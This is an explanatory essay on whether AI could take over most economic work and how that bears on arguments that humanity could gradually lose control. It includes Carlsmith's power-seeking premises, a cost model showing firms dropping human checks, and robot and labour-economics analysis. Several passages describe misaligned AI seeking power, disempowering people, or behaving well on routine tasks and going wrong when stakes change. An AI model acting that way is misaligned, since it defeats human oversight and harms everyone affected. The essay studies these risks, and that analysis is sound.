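# When AI systems would run most of the economy, and what that would mean for human control

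## What does the claim say, and what argument rests on it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots could one day do most of the work that people now do for pay, including running power grids and managing companies. Economists who study this possibility focus mainly on wages and growth. Researchers concerned with the risks of AI study it because it is the starting point for an argument that humanity could gradually lose control of its own future through a long series of ordinary business decisions.

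In its plainest form the argument has four steps:

1. AI systems become able to do most economic tasks.
2. People find it attractive to let them.
3. AI systems therefore come to make most decisions, because doing a task means making the decisions inside it.
4. If those systems do not serve human ends, people lose control of the future.

Steps 1 and 2 together are the economic claim. Someone could accept both and still reject the conclusion, expecting that people will own the machines, direct them and live well on the proceeds. If AI never becomes able to do most work, or if people decline to hand that work over, the argument gives no reason to expect a loss of human control. People could still lose control in other ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for instance, includes the possibility that people deliberately release a highly autonomous system.

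### Tasks, agents and control

An economic task is a piece of work that someone pays for, such as drafting a lease or restocking a shelf. A job is a bundle of tasks. If software drafts every lease in a law office, it has taken over one task, but the lawyer who used to draft them may still have a job doing the remaining tasks.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's accounting software, to carry out a task over many steps. A simple chatbot only answers questions, so a person can read a bad answer and ignore it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that because agents act on their own, it is harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm.

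Delegation means letting an AI system decide or act in someone's place, with or without a person checking. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that delegation involves more than dividing up a project, because it transfers authority and responsibility along with the work. They also describe how delegation can vary, since a firm may prescribe every step or let an agent choose its own sub-goals, and may monitor it continuously or only occasionally. So "AI does the bookkeeping" can describe firms where people have very different amounts of control.

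Oversight means that people check what AI systems do and have the power to correct or stop them. It is limited by what management researchers call the span of control, the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. Tomašev and colleagues think it is crucial to find out how many AI agents one expert can watch without tiring or letting too many errors through.

An AI system is aligned when it pursues what its developers and users want, and misaligned when it pursues something else. Misalignment differs from incompetence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market but misjudges a share. That system is incompetent rather than misaligned, because it was trying to do the right thing. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation.

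Human control is the hardest of these terms, and much of the literature on losing it never defines it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make that complaint and offer a definition: control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account anyone in control needs four things:

- the ability to set goals and to reset them later;
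- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way;
- subordinate parts whose goals fit those of the whole.

In their example, a farmer who brings in a great harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry. In the same way, controlling an AI system differs from controlling the things people care about, such as a reliable food supply. People might keep the food supply secure without directing every system involved in it, and they might lose it to AI-driven disruption even if no AI system had gained control of anything.

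Most official definitions of loss of control concern the AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared many such definitions and found that they disagree even on whether the loss has to be hard to reverse. The goal-based meaning fits the economic argument better. The worry is that, even if no individual AI system escapes, people will lose the ability to set the goals that large systems such as markets and governments serve, to see whether those systems meet them, and to change course.

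### How the argument came to rest on the economy

Early arguments about AI risk relied little on labour markets. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described the danger of a misaligned system whose abilities would jump suddenly, so that it might overpower everyone before anyone had given it much work to do. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) described how other writers dropped the assumption of a sudden jump. Among them were Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, who still worried about alignment and argued that misaligned AI could lead to a future no longer determined by human values, even if progress were gradual.

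Without a sudden jump in abilities, AI would have to acquire influence some other way, and it could do so through ordinary adoption by firms and governments. This version of the argument faces an objection that the older one avoided. If abilities grow slowly, people should see misaligned systems fail in small ways first, and fix them. The usual reply is that a faulty system can still be profitable enough to keep, but that is a prediction about how firms and regulators behave, and it needs its own evidence.

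Christiano set out the gradual version in a 2014 essay, *Three impacts of machine intelligence*. He expected growth to accelerate and human wages to fall, probably very far. He also expected human values to stop being the only goal-directed force shaping the future, which he thought was more speculative than the other two impacts but more important in the long run. His example was PepsiCo, which answers to human interests today because it consists of people working together. If machines managed it, it could keep making useful products in pursuit of aims that no person cares about.

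He states the economic claim strongly. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a 2024 entry on a research group's wiki ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), quotes him describing a world where machines do "nearly all productive work, including management, investment, and the design of new machines". "Nearly all" is more than "most", and the kinds of work he names are the ones that determine an economy's direction.

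Carlsmith's version is the most formal. He asks whether six premises will all come true by 2070, and the economic ones lead. It will become possible and financially feasible to build a certain kind of AI system, and there will be strong incentives to build and deploy it. The other four carry the argument to catastrophe:

- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive to deploy anyway.
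- Some deployed systems will seek power, with very damaging effects.
- Their power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
- That outcome will amount to an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The systems Carlsmith has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world good enough to predict what gaining power over people would bring. None of this requires AI to do most jobs. Carlsmith says that if he had to pick a sharper threshold, it would be machines doing roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he adds that the danger does not depend on it. An economy in which people still cook, nurse and lay bricks could satisfy his first premise, so doubts about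 robots are a much weaker objection to his argument than to Christiano's.

Carlsmith is more hesitant about incentives than the bare premise suggests. He assumes that firms will want to automate powerful tasks, but he questions whether they will need systems that plan with a broad view of the world. Translating a text, for example, does not seem to require such a system. Companies might split even a chief executive's long-term planning among several limited systems. One would generate plans, another would predict their effect on earnings, a third would predict whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth would break it into tasks. People could do some of these steps themselves, as a check. But the set as a whole would still plan, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that efficiency will push companies to remove the humans who slow the process down.

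Grace, writing for AI Impacts with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, frames the argument in terms of decisions, whereas Christiano framed it in terms of work. In their version, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so most decisions probably go to them wherever competence matters. They also get to make some decisions that nobody gave them, because better decision-making lets them manipulate situations. If AI makes most decisions, people lose control of the future, and the future turns out badly by human standards. Being cheaper or faster might be enough of an advantage, so a system that reasons no better than a clerk could still take over the clerk's decisions.

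AI Impacts also gives the main counterargument. People already own software that is far better than they are at its task and makes many "decisions" while carrying out their will, yet they do not generally seem disempowered by it. This is a good objection to any version of the claim that merely counts decisions. For example, a driver who lets a navigation app choose every turn still picks the destination.

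The gradual version is no longer a minority concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, among the ways humans could lose control.

### What has to happen before a task changes hands

In the argument's second step, "attractive" covers several conditions. A machine takes over a task only if it is able and allowed to do the task, the cost favours using it, and people choose to use it.

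Ability means that a machine can do the task to the required standard at some cost. The cost condition is that using the machine, including the cost of checking and errors, is cheaper than paying a person. Machines that can do a task fail the cost condition more often than demonstrations of AI suggest. Tomašev and colleagues point out that in critical work, rigorous monitoring may cost so much that a person is cheaper, even where an AI agent could do the task. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* models technical proficiency, the cost of labour and the firm's decision to adopt as separate inputs.

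Permission depends on law and trust. Even if a machine can do a task well and cheaply, a statute may reserve the task for a licensed person, or customers may refuse to deal with the machine. Stix and colleagues likewise separate an AI system's capabilities from its permissions, meaning its authorisations to use them. An operator can withhold permissions from a very capable system.

Human choice is the condition that arguments about AI most often leave out. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička complains that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, as though nobody would organise, strike or vote against it. The complaint also applies to the AI Impacts wording, in which decisions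 pass to AI because it is more competent, with no account of who hands them over or why nobody objects. It applies less well to Christiano, who did consider refusal and thought that preventing broad adoption would take significant coordination, because each employer would gain by using the machines whatever the others did.

Carlsmith's "financially feasible" is about whether anyone can afford to build the systems, which is an easier condition to meet than costing less than human workers. His "strong incentives" covers both cost and choice without separating them. None of these wordings treats the law as a separate step.

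Separating the conditions also changes what counts as evidence for each. A high score on a test of accounting problems is evidence only about ability. Whether firms use AI for their accounts depends on all four conditions, so a survey showing low use cannot show that AI is incapable of the work.

### Most of what?

"Most economic tasks" can mean at least three things: most jobs, most of the value that work produces, or most of the decisions that direct the rest of the economy. These can differ widely, as an invented economy of 100 workers shows. Eighty provide care, food and transport and earn 40% of all pay, used here as a rough measure of value. Nineteen do office work and earn 55%. One decides where investment goes and earns 5%.

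| AI takes over | Share of jobs | Share of value | Steers the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care, food and transport | 80% | 40% | No |
| Office work | 19% | 55% | Partly |
| Investment decisions | 1% | 5% | Yes |

An AI system that replaced only the investor would barely change employment statistics, but it would largely determine what the other 99 people work on in ten years.

Existing companies already show a milder form of this split. Tomašev and colleagues observe that in ride-hailing and logistics, software assigns and sequences the work and sets the performance measures, while people do the driving. A count of driving jobs would show no automation, even though software has taken over many of the managerial decisions.

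The readings converge at the extreme, at least in what AI would be able to do. *What will remain for people to do* defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as machines that perform all economically useful tasks more productively than people, which covers every job and every decision. Before that point, it matters which work AI takes over first. The blog essay *Ascended Economy?* describes a possible economy in which automated investors fund automated companies with automated workers, until people become irrelevant to most economic activity. The new element is that no person decides where the money goes, whereas factories have used machines for two centuries.

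Steering decisions matter most for human control because some goals serve others. Chin and colleagues describe this hierarchy and note that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. A factory owner who cannot follow what each robot is doing still controls the factory if she decides what it makes and can tell whether it is making it. But if AI systems decide what to invest in, whom to hire and how to design the next generation of machines, even a large human workforce may be carrying out goals that no person set. The number of jobs still matters indirectly, because people can bargain by withholding work that the economy needs.

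Which people are in control matters too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, quotes one who feared that people would delegate more and more decisions to AI tools belonging to two companies, whose owners would gain influence. Control would stay with humans in that future, but with very few of them.

People can also hand over a steering decision without losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option to replace the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A board that lets an AI system run its company keeps control as long as its members can tell if the company is drifting from their aims and can put someone else in charge.

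## When does it pay to hand a task to AI?

Of the conditions that must hold before a task changes hands, cost is the easiest to put into numbers. Take a firm that knows an AI system can do a task and that the law allows it. On one side of the comparison is the wage for the task. On the other are four costs:

- **Running:** what the firm pays each time the system does the task, mostly for compute.
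- **Set-up:** what it pays to build or buy the system and connect it to its own data and software, spread over all the tasks the system will do.
- **Checking:** the wages of whoever reviews the output.
- **Errors:** the share of tasks that go wrong without anyone noticing, times the average loss when one does.

AI is cost-effective if the four costs add up to less than the wage. A strict comparison would also add the cost of human mistakes to the wage. A clerk who charges $60 a task and makes a $2,000 mistake once in 200 tasks costs an average of $70 a task.

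### A worked example

A hypothetical firm pays a person $60 to prepare a customs declaration. An AI system does it for $5. For another $10, a colleague can check the AI's work and catch every error, and someone then redoes any faulty declaration for $60. An uncaught error costs the firm $2,000. To keep the sums simple, this example leaves out human mistakes in preparing declarations and the cost of setting up the AI.

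If the system gets a fraction *e* of its declarations wrong, the average cost per task in dollars is 15 + 60*e* with the check and 5 + 2,000*e* without it.

| Error rate | AI with a human check | AI without a check | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $18.00 | $105.00 | $60 |
| 1% | $15.60 | $25.00 | $60 |
| 0.5% | $15.30 | $15.00 | $60 |
| 0.1% | $15.06 | $7.00 | $60 |

At a 5% error rate, the firm saves $42 a task by using the AI, provided someone checks its work. If nobody did, the firm would do better to keep the person. With the check, the AI remains cheaper than the person until it fails on three tasks out of four, so a firm can profit from quite unreliable AI if checking is cheap. But if the check took almost as long as the task and cost $50, the firm would save only $2 a task at a 5% error rate.

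The two AI options cost the same at an error rate of about 0.5%. Below that, the firm saves money by removing the human check. At 0.1%, the check costs $10 and prevents losses that average $1.94, so a manager who keeps it has to justify a net cost of $8.06 per task. Human oversight can therefore disappear because AI gets better, even if nobody decides that oversight is unimportant.

Firms can also check only the risky cases. Suppose the error rate is 1% and the system can flag the tenth of its outputs that contains nine-tenths of the errors. Checking only those costs $8.54 a task on average, less than either checking everything or checking nothing. A person still reviews some of the work, but sees only the outputs the system flagged.

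Real checkers also miss some errors. A check that catches half the errors is worth half as much as one that catches them all, so the firm would drop it sooner, when the error rate fell to about 1% rather than 0.5%.

### What the firm's sum leaves out

The calculation works well for frequent, modest errors because a firm can measure how often they occur. If it checks 600 declarations and finds no mistakes, it can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.5%. It would have to check about three million without finding a disaster to be equally confident that disasters occur less than once in a million declarations.

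Suppose that, besides the AI's ordinary errors, one task in a million causes a $10 million loss that a checker would have prevented. That adds $10 to the average cost of an unchecked task, which is more than the $8.06 the firm saves by dropping the check. But a firm that does 50,000 tasks a year has a 61% chance of going ten years without such a loss, and until one happens, its accounts will show a saving of about $400,000 a year, so dropping the check will look like a good decision.

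AI makes this worse in two ways. Copies of one model share its flaws, so errors that would have been spread among human clerks over a decade could all happen in one afternoon. And a low error rate on past tasks is weak evidence of how a misaligned system will behave, because such a system might do routine work well and go wrong only when the stakes or the opportunities change.

The calculation also depends on liability, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If this one has only $2 million, it will count the disaster as an expected cost of $2 a task, and dropping the check will look profitable even to a manager who knows the true odds.

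Even in the ordinary case, the cheapest choice for a firm may not be the cheapest overall if other people bear part of the loss. If customers bear $1,800 of each $2,000 loss and cannot recover it, a task with a 5% error rate costs the firm $18 with the check and $15 without it. The firm therefore removes the check, although the total cost to everyone is then $105 a task. Courts and insurers can correct this by making the firm pay, but only if someone can trace the loss to it. That is hard when the harm is small, delayed or spread over many people.

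The example also assumes that someone can still redo a faulty declaration for $60. After some years of leaving declarations to AI, the firm may no longer have anyone who knows how to do one.

### Set-up costs

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, showed how much difference set-up can make. Earlier studies had mostly counted the tasks that AI might be able to do. This one asked which of them a firm would want to automate, for one kind of AI: computer vision, or software that interprets images. The researchers worked in four steps:

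1. They went through a US government database of 19,265 work tasks and identified 420 that depend on looking at something, such as inspecting products for damage.
2. They surveyed people familiar with the jobs about how accurate a system would have to be, and what it would cost to collect more examples for training it.
3. They estimated the cost of building a system that accurate. Engineering alone came to $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year for maintenance, over an assumed life of five years.
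4. They compared this with what each firm pays its workers for the time they spend on the task.

In an example from Svanberg and colleagues, bakers at a small bakery spend about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients have spoiled. With five bakers each earning $48,000 a year, a camera system could save the bakery roughly $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. A chain with a thousand bakers would save $2.9 million a year from the same system and might well buy it. The researchers use the term "minimum viable scale" for the point where the machine's average cost falls to the cost of human labor.

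Most firms were below that threshold. Visual tasks accounted for 1.6% of all pay in US businesses outside farming, and automation would have saved firms money on only 23% of that, or 0.4% of all pay. Changing any single cost assumption raised the 23% to no more than 33%. A "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and a small engineering team raised it to 49%. The rest was still cheaper to leave with people, because it takes up only a few minutes here and there in the days of workers at many small firms.

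One weakness is that the engineering cost figure comes from a single case study of a project that predicted trends over time and did not involve images. The sensitivity tests partly address this, since cutting engineering costs by four-fifths still left most of the work with people.

The 23% figure is now out of date because it assumes that each firm pays for its own system. A bakery today can send a photograph to a general-purpose model and pay a small fee for an answer, while the developer spreads the cost of training over millions of customers. Svanberg and colleagues expected that AI sold as a service would make automation more attractive for this reason. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) studies the same kind of visual tasks with a finer measure of difficulty, which separates a system that must make 20 simple yes-or-no judgements from one that must tell 500 animal species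 apart. It estimates that the cost-effective share is about 11% of the pay for such work when each firm builds its own system, and much higher when a service spreads the fixed costs. It also finds that the cheapest choice is often partial automation, where AI does the easier portion and people do the rest.

Set-up still costs money, because someone has to connect the model to the firm's records, write its instructions and work out what to do when it fails. If the customs firm had to pay the engineering bill that Svanberg and colleagues assumed, it would need to process about 71,000 declarations over five years, saving $42 on each, to recover the cost. A large freight company would easily handle that many, but most small ones would not.

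### What an AI run costs

With general-purpose models, more of the cost comes from running the system and less from setting it up. Developers usually charge by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word, so the cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens used. The price has tended to fall as computing gets cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that computing costs would fall by 22% a year. But the number of tokens has tended to rise, because an agent that plans, searches, tries things and reviews its own work uses far more than a chatbot answering one question. If the price per token fell by 90% and the agent used 20 times as many tokens, the task would cost twice as much.

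People appear to spend more on work that is worth more. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which draws on records of how customers use the company's Claude models, found that the number of tokens used to produce an output rises with the output's estimated value. This compares different tasks at one time, so it does not show that any given task is getting more expensive. Blockworks' *Friday Charts*, a financial newsletter, reports that agents are getting more expensive, and that AI is far cheaper than people for writing code while people remain competitive in call centres and data entry. A newsletter's charts are weak evidence for either claim, but the contrast between jobs makes sense. A $20 AI run is worth paying for when a programmer's task costs hundreds of dollars, but not when a clerk can type up a form for $1.

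The best models are too expensive for much ordinary work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write that "many tasks already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2", Anthropic's most capable generally available model in November 2026. Their research company, SemiAnalysis, built its test around fields where a stronger model is worth the money, including chip design, law and finance, and left out government and real estate. OpenAI's models offered the best value across almost the whole cost range, except at the very cheapest end, where a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did. A firm could use an expensive model for contracts and a cheap one for invoices.

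Spending more on AI per task can make it worthwhile to hand over more work, so rising spending is not necessarily a reason to doubt that AI will take over much of it. Suppose the customs firm in the worked example can pay $12 a run, instead of $5, for a system that checks its own work and cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.1%. Running this system without a human check costs $14 a task, compared with $18 for the cheaper system with one. The firm saves $4 a task by buying the more expensive system and no longer employing the checker.

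### Robots

Physical work has a different cost structure because replacing each worker requires a machine that someone has to build, power and repair. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (September 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to distinguish what robots can do from what they can do cheaply. It defines a robot as any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, including driverless cars and warehouse carts as well as humanoids.

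According to Anthropic, robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs. Those tasks fill 34% of all working hours. But robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

The work robots "can perform" here includes work they can do only in places designed for them, such as assembly lines. A robot that can sort parts there may be useless in a garage. The study distinguished this work from work robots can do in orderly places like warehouses and in unpredictable ones like roads, 최 (2026) explains in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, an article for the Korean news site inews24. About two-thirds of the 34% is in spaces built for robots, according to the investor Palihapitiya (2026) in *Physical AI*.

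The gap between 34% and 0.3% also arises because jobs are bundles of tasks. Packing is one of the few occupations where robots compete on cost, and they can do 97% of the work. A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves heavy parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. 최 reports that automating all of that would cost about five times as much as the welder.

Estimates of a robot's hourly cost vary so much that they are hard to use without knowing what they include. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, a commentary Minevich (2026) wrote with Navin Chaddha, compares several. The consultancy Roland Berger estimates $2, which covers energy, software, network and maintenance but not the robot itself. The bank JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12, and reports from early industrial sites put the cost above $35.

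### Will it take 40 years?

The 40-year figure depends almost entirely on how fast robot prices fall. Palihapitiya puts the fall needed to reach the 10% share at about 70%. Prices have fallen by about 3% a year, and at that rate a 70% fall takes 40 years. At 6% a year it would take just under 20 years, and at 12% a little over nine. Anthropic's fastest scenario, in which costs fall up to four times faster than before, reaches 10% around 2040, which implies an average fall of about 8% a year.

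The cost of robot work is likely to fall faster than 3% a year. Anthropic measures cost per unit of work, so a robot that works faster or needs less supervision becomes cheaper even if its price stays the same. Minevich cites a JPMorgan estimate that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one human worker. If better software closed that gap, the cost of a humanoid's work would halve, a drop that would take 23 years at the historical rate. Better software would lower costs less for a single-purpose machine that already runs at full speed.

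Longer hours have a similar effect. The robot maker Agility expects its next model to cost about $400,000 over five years. The company calculates, as Minevich reports, that this comes to about $40 an hour if the robot works one shift and $20 if it works two. Agility puts the full cost of a human worker at $30 an hour, so its robot is cheaper only if it works more than about 2,700 hours a year. A warehouse that runs day and night can use a robot for that many hours, but a school kitchen can't. These figures are projections from a company that is trying to attract investors and that had $1.78 million in sales and an operating loss of $140.2 million in 2025.

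*What Would You Do if Labor Was Free?*, a post on the robotics blog It Can Think, argues that good robots are becoming so cheap that the main barrier is now intelligence rather than cost. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding less than it seems to, because a robot that is cheap to buy but drops every tenth box is still expensive per box moved. Progress in intelligence would therefore lower the cost per finished task. In a sign of such progress, the robot company Figure says, according to Palihapitiya, that training on videos of people raised the share of household tasks its robot fully completed in unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%.

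Experience is still a reason for caution. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of forecasts about general-purpose robots. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst put the real market ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected a robot in every household by 2020. The same researchers put Claude models in charge of a simulated robot, in situations chosen to provoke failures. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The loss per error can be much higher once a system has arms, though these runs don't estimate how often such an error would happen in a real home. Until error rates fall a long way, a household robot may need a person watching it, and then it saves very little.

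Forty years seems closer to the slow end of the range than the middle, since it assumes that recent advances in AI won't make costs fall faster. But the next few years may bring little visible change even if costs have already begun to fall faster. By 최's figures, a further 20% drop in robot prices would raise the share of working hours where robots are cost-competitive to only 0.8%, and most of the rise to 10% comes after that. Even 10% is far from most work. If robots were free, they still couldn't do more than the 34% of hours they can handle today, and Anthropic finds that each year they learn to do only about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do before. At that pace, it would take 34 years to halve the physical work they can't do.

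## If AI could do every task, would people keep any?

A firm deciding whether to automate one task can take wages and the price of compute as given, but both change when the whole economy automates. People who lose one kind of work look for another and push down its wage, and compute being used to design drugs can't also be used to answer a hotel's phones. So people might keep some tasks even if AI could do all of them. Economists' models of such an economy differ on how much work people would keep, what it would pay and whether anyone would need it done.

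### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from an economic definition of AGI: for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can replace a person. Compute here includes energy and control of machinery, so the definition covers physical work. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ compute needed per unit of work)

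Total output depends on the amount of each kind of work, and doubling every amount doubles output. Compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. Markets are competitive, so people and compute go where they add the most to output, and each earns what it adds.

The model divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Work is a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless the amount of that work also grows or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while both the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit stay limited. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include food, shelter, energy, infrastructure, science, logistics, security and decision making. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges.

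Restrepo proves that machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose repairs are a bottleneck and only people do them. The number of people is fixed, so the number of repairs is too, while growing compute expands everything else. The value of an extra repair therefore rises without limit. A machine needs a fixed amount of compute to do that repair, and the value of that compute doesn't rise in the same way. Eventually the repair is worth more than the compute, and machines start doing repairs. People can remain the only ones doing some supplementary work, because an extra unit of it may never become valuable enough to justify the compute.

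An invented economy shows what happens to wages. Each unit of output takes one hour of planning and one hour of repairs. A machine needs 1 unit of compute for an hour of planning and 4 for an hour of repairs, so machines working alone use 5 units of compute per unit of output. There are also 25 people, who can do either task. A person saves 4 units of compute by spending an hour on repairs but only 1 by planning, so all 25 do repairs. Their skill is worth 25 × 4 = 100 units of compute, and output is one-fifth of the total:

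output = 1/5 × (compute + 100)

Restrepo's general result has the same form. When all work is a bottleneck, output eventually equals *A* × (*Q* + *H*), where *A* is the output from one more unit of compute, *Q* is the economy's compute, and *H* is the compute needed to replace all human skill.

| Machine compute | Output | Wage per person | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0.8 | 20 | 50% |
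| 900 | 200 | 0.8 | 20 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 2,000 | 0.8 | 20 | 1% |

The wage stays above zero because compute is scarce. An hour of human repairs frees 4 units of compute, which produce 0.8 units of output elsewhere, so the wage is 0.8. It stays there however rich the economy becomes, because an hour of repairs never frees more than 4 units. All the growth goes to the owners of compute, and labour's share of income tends to zero.

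Supplementary work doesn't change this. Suppose the economy also has a portrait painter, and matching an hour of her work would take 40 units of compute. Those 40 units could produce 8 units of output elsewhere, while buyers value the portrait at only 3, so the painter keeps her job and earns more than the repairers. But she can never earn more than 8 an hour, because above that price it would be more profitable to have machines paint.

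People as a group still earn more than they did before AI. Without machines, the 25 people would have split their time between the two tasks and produced 12.5 units of output, or 0.5 each. Any of them could still withdraw and work the old way, so no employer can hire them for less than 0.5. Restrepo proves a general version of this, in which workers could always set up a "no-AGI zone", as long as labour and compute are the only scarce resources.

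The long run in this model could be decades away. Restrepo puts the computing power of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that of all the world's computers at 10²¹, so eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all the computers. Machine compute would have to double 23 to 30 times before labour's share fell to 1%. At one doubling every two years, that would take 46 to 60 years. It would happen sooner if AI needed less compute than a brain to do the same work, or if compute grew faster.

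### Comparative advantage

People who are optimistic about jobs often cite comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo developed to explain trade. A country that is better at producing everything still gains by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest from others. By the same reasoning, AI should do the tasks where its lead is greatest, leaving the rest to people.

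Restrepo agrees that people will specialise, as the 25 people in the example do, but he denies that this leaves them any task that only they do. In Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but not necessarily both. If one country is far larger, it produces both goods and its costs determine their relative prices. The AI economy corresponds to the larger country. With 9,900 units of compute, the invented economy needs 2,000 hours of repairs. People have the comparative advantage in repairs, but they can supply only 25 hours, so AI must do the rest.

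The theory of comparative advantage also doesn't predict how the gains from trade will change over time, as Korinek (2024) points out in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines at something, yet the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

Within a single firm, people may even lose tasks they do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. If AI does the steps before and after a given step, it can be cheapest to let AI do that step too, even if a person would do it better. The paper's data fit this model: AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. A manager's approval halfway through an automated process could disappear this way.

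### Many jobs, few of the decisions

In Restrepo's model, most people could still have jobs. He calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be worth automating, because compute will have more important uses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, presents this as a prediction, but the model doesn't support one, because it is equally consistent with all work being a bottleneck, in which case machines would do some of every kind of work.

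If Restrepo's examples are roughly right, though, few of those jobs would let people steer the economy. People could go on cooking in restaurants, writing novels and designing clothes while machines take over energy, logistics, security and decision making. In the invented economy, everyone has a job and earns more than before, but machines do all the planning. The market puts people in the jobs where they save the most compute, and those may not be the jobs that would let them keep control.

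The result would change only slightly if planning were the task that used more compute. People would then all be planners, but machines, with 9,900 units of compute, would still do almost 99% of the planning.

Two features of the model limit what we can learn from it about human control. It treats decision making as a quantity of work, like repairs, so it doesn't distinguish choosing a delivery route from choosing what a company is for. It also measures output by what people value, so it assumes that the machines serve human ends. The model can show that people might stop making decisions themselves, but not whether the machines' decisions would then lead to outcomes people dislike.

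Restrepo's title refers to a different loss, which is that the economy would no longer depend on people's work. He writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI economy "we would not be missed". A strike by people in supplementary jobs would be inconvenient but wouldn't stop growth, so workers would have much less bargaining power.

### What Restrepo's critics dispute

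Some things are valuable because a person does them. *Discussion*, a reply by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) published with Restrepo's paper, gives the example of sport, where human struggle and achievement are part of what spectators pay for. No amount of compute can replace an athlete if the audience wants to see a human being. This is a good objection to Restrepo's definition of AGI, but it barely weakens his conclusion. Thompson and colleagues also show that growth doesn't require machines to do all work. Machines only need to do a set of tasks that lets output expand indefinitely without the others, so athletes could keep their jobs without growth depending on them.

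Scarce resources are a more serious problem for Restrepo's claim that workers come out ahead. If production also needs land or rare-earth metals, people who withdraw to work in the old way have to compete with the AI economy for them. The comparison with horses is closer here, since a horse needs pasture and the land may be worth more for something else. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails in this case, but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents added together would still rise. Even then, a tenant who owns no land could end up worse off, because the rents go to landowners.

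The claim about wages also depends on the starting point. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, but today's economy is already partly automated. Suppose the machines in the invented economy can plan but can't yet do repairs, and that there is more than enough compute for planning. The 25 people then do all the repairs, output is 25, and each person earns 1 because repairs limit output. When machines can do repairs too, the wage falls to 0.8. Workers still earn more than they did before AI, but 20% less than they did when machines could only plan.

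In Restrepo's account, the effect of the transition on wages depends on what holds back automation. If it is a shortage of compute, machines take over each task gradually and total wages rise throughout. If it is a missing algorithm, firms adopt the algorithm as soon as it works, and the workers affected can suddenly lose income. Workers whose tasks AI still can't do may earn a large premium in the meantime.

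The model also assumes that compute keeps growing, which someone has to pay for. Thompson and colleagues point out that progress in ordinary processors slowed from 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 to 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms made up for much of this. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, whereas more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. But algorithms have theoretical limits too. If both kinds of progress slowed, the cost of computing power would rise in proportion to the amount added, and investors might stop adding it while people were still cheaper at many tasks. In the invented economy, if compute stopped growing at 900 units, labour would keep 10% of income permanently.

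One piece of evidence for this worry is out of date. In October 2025 the critics cited ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI scored 16% and humans averaged 62%. Newer AI systems have scored well above the human average. The critics' argument about cost doesn't depend on this test.

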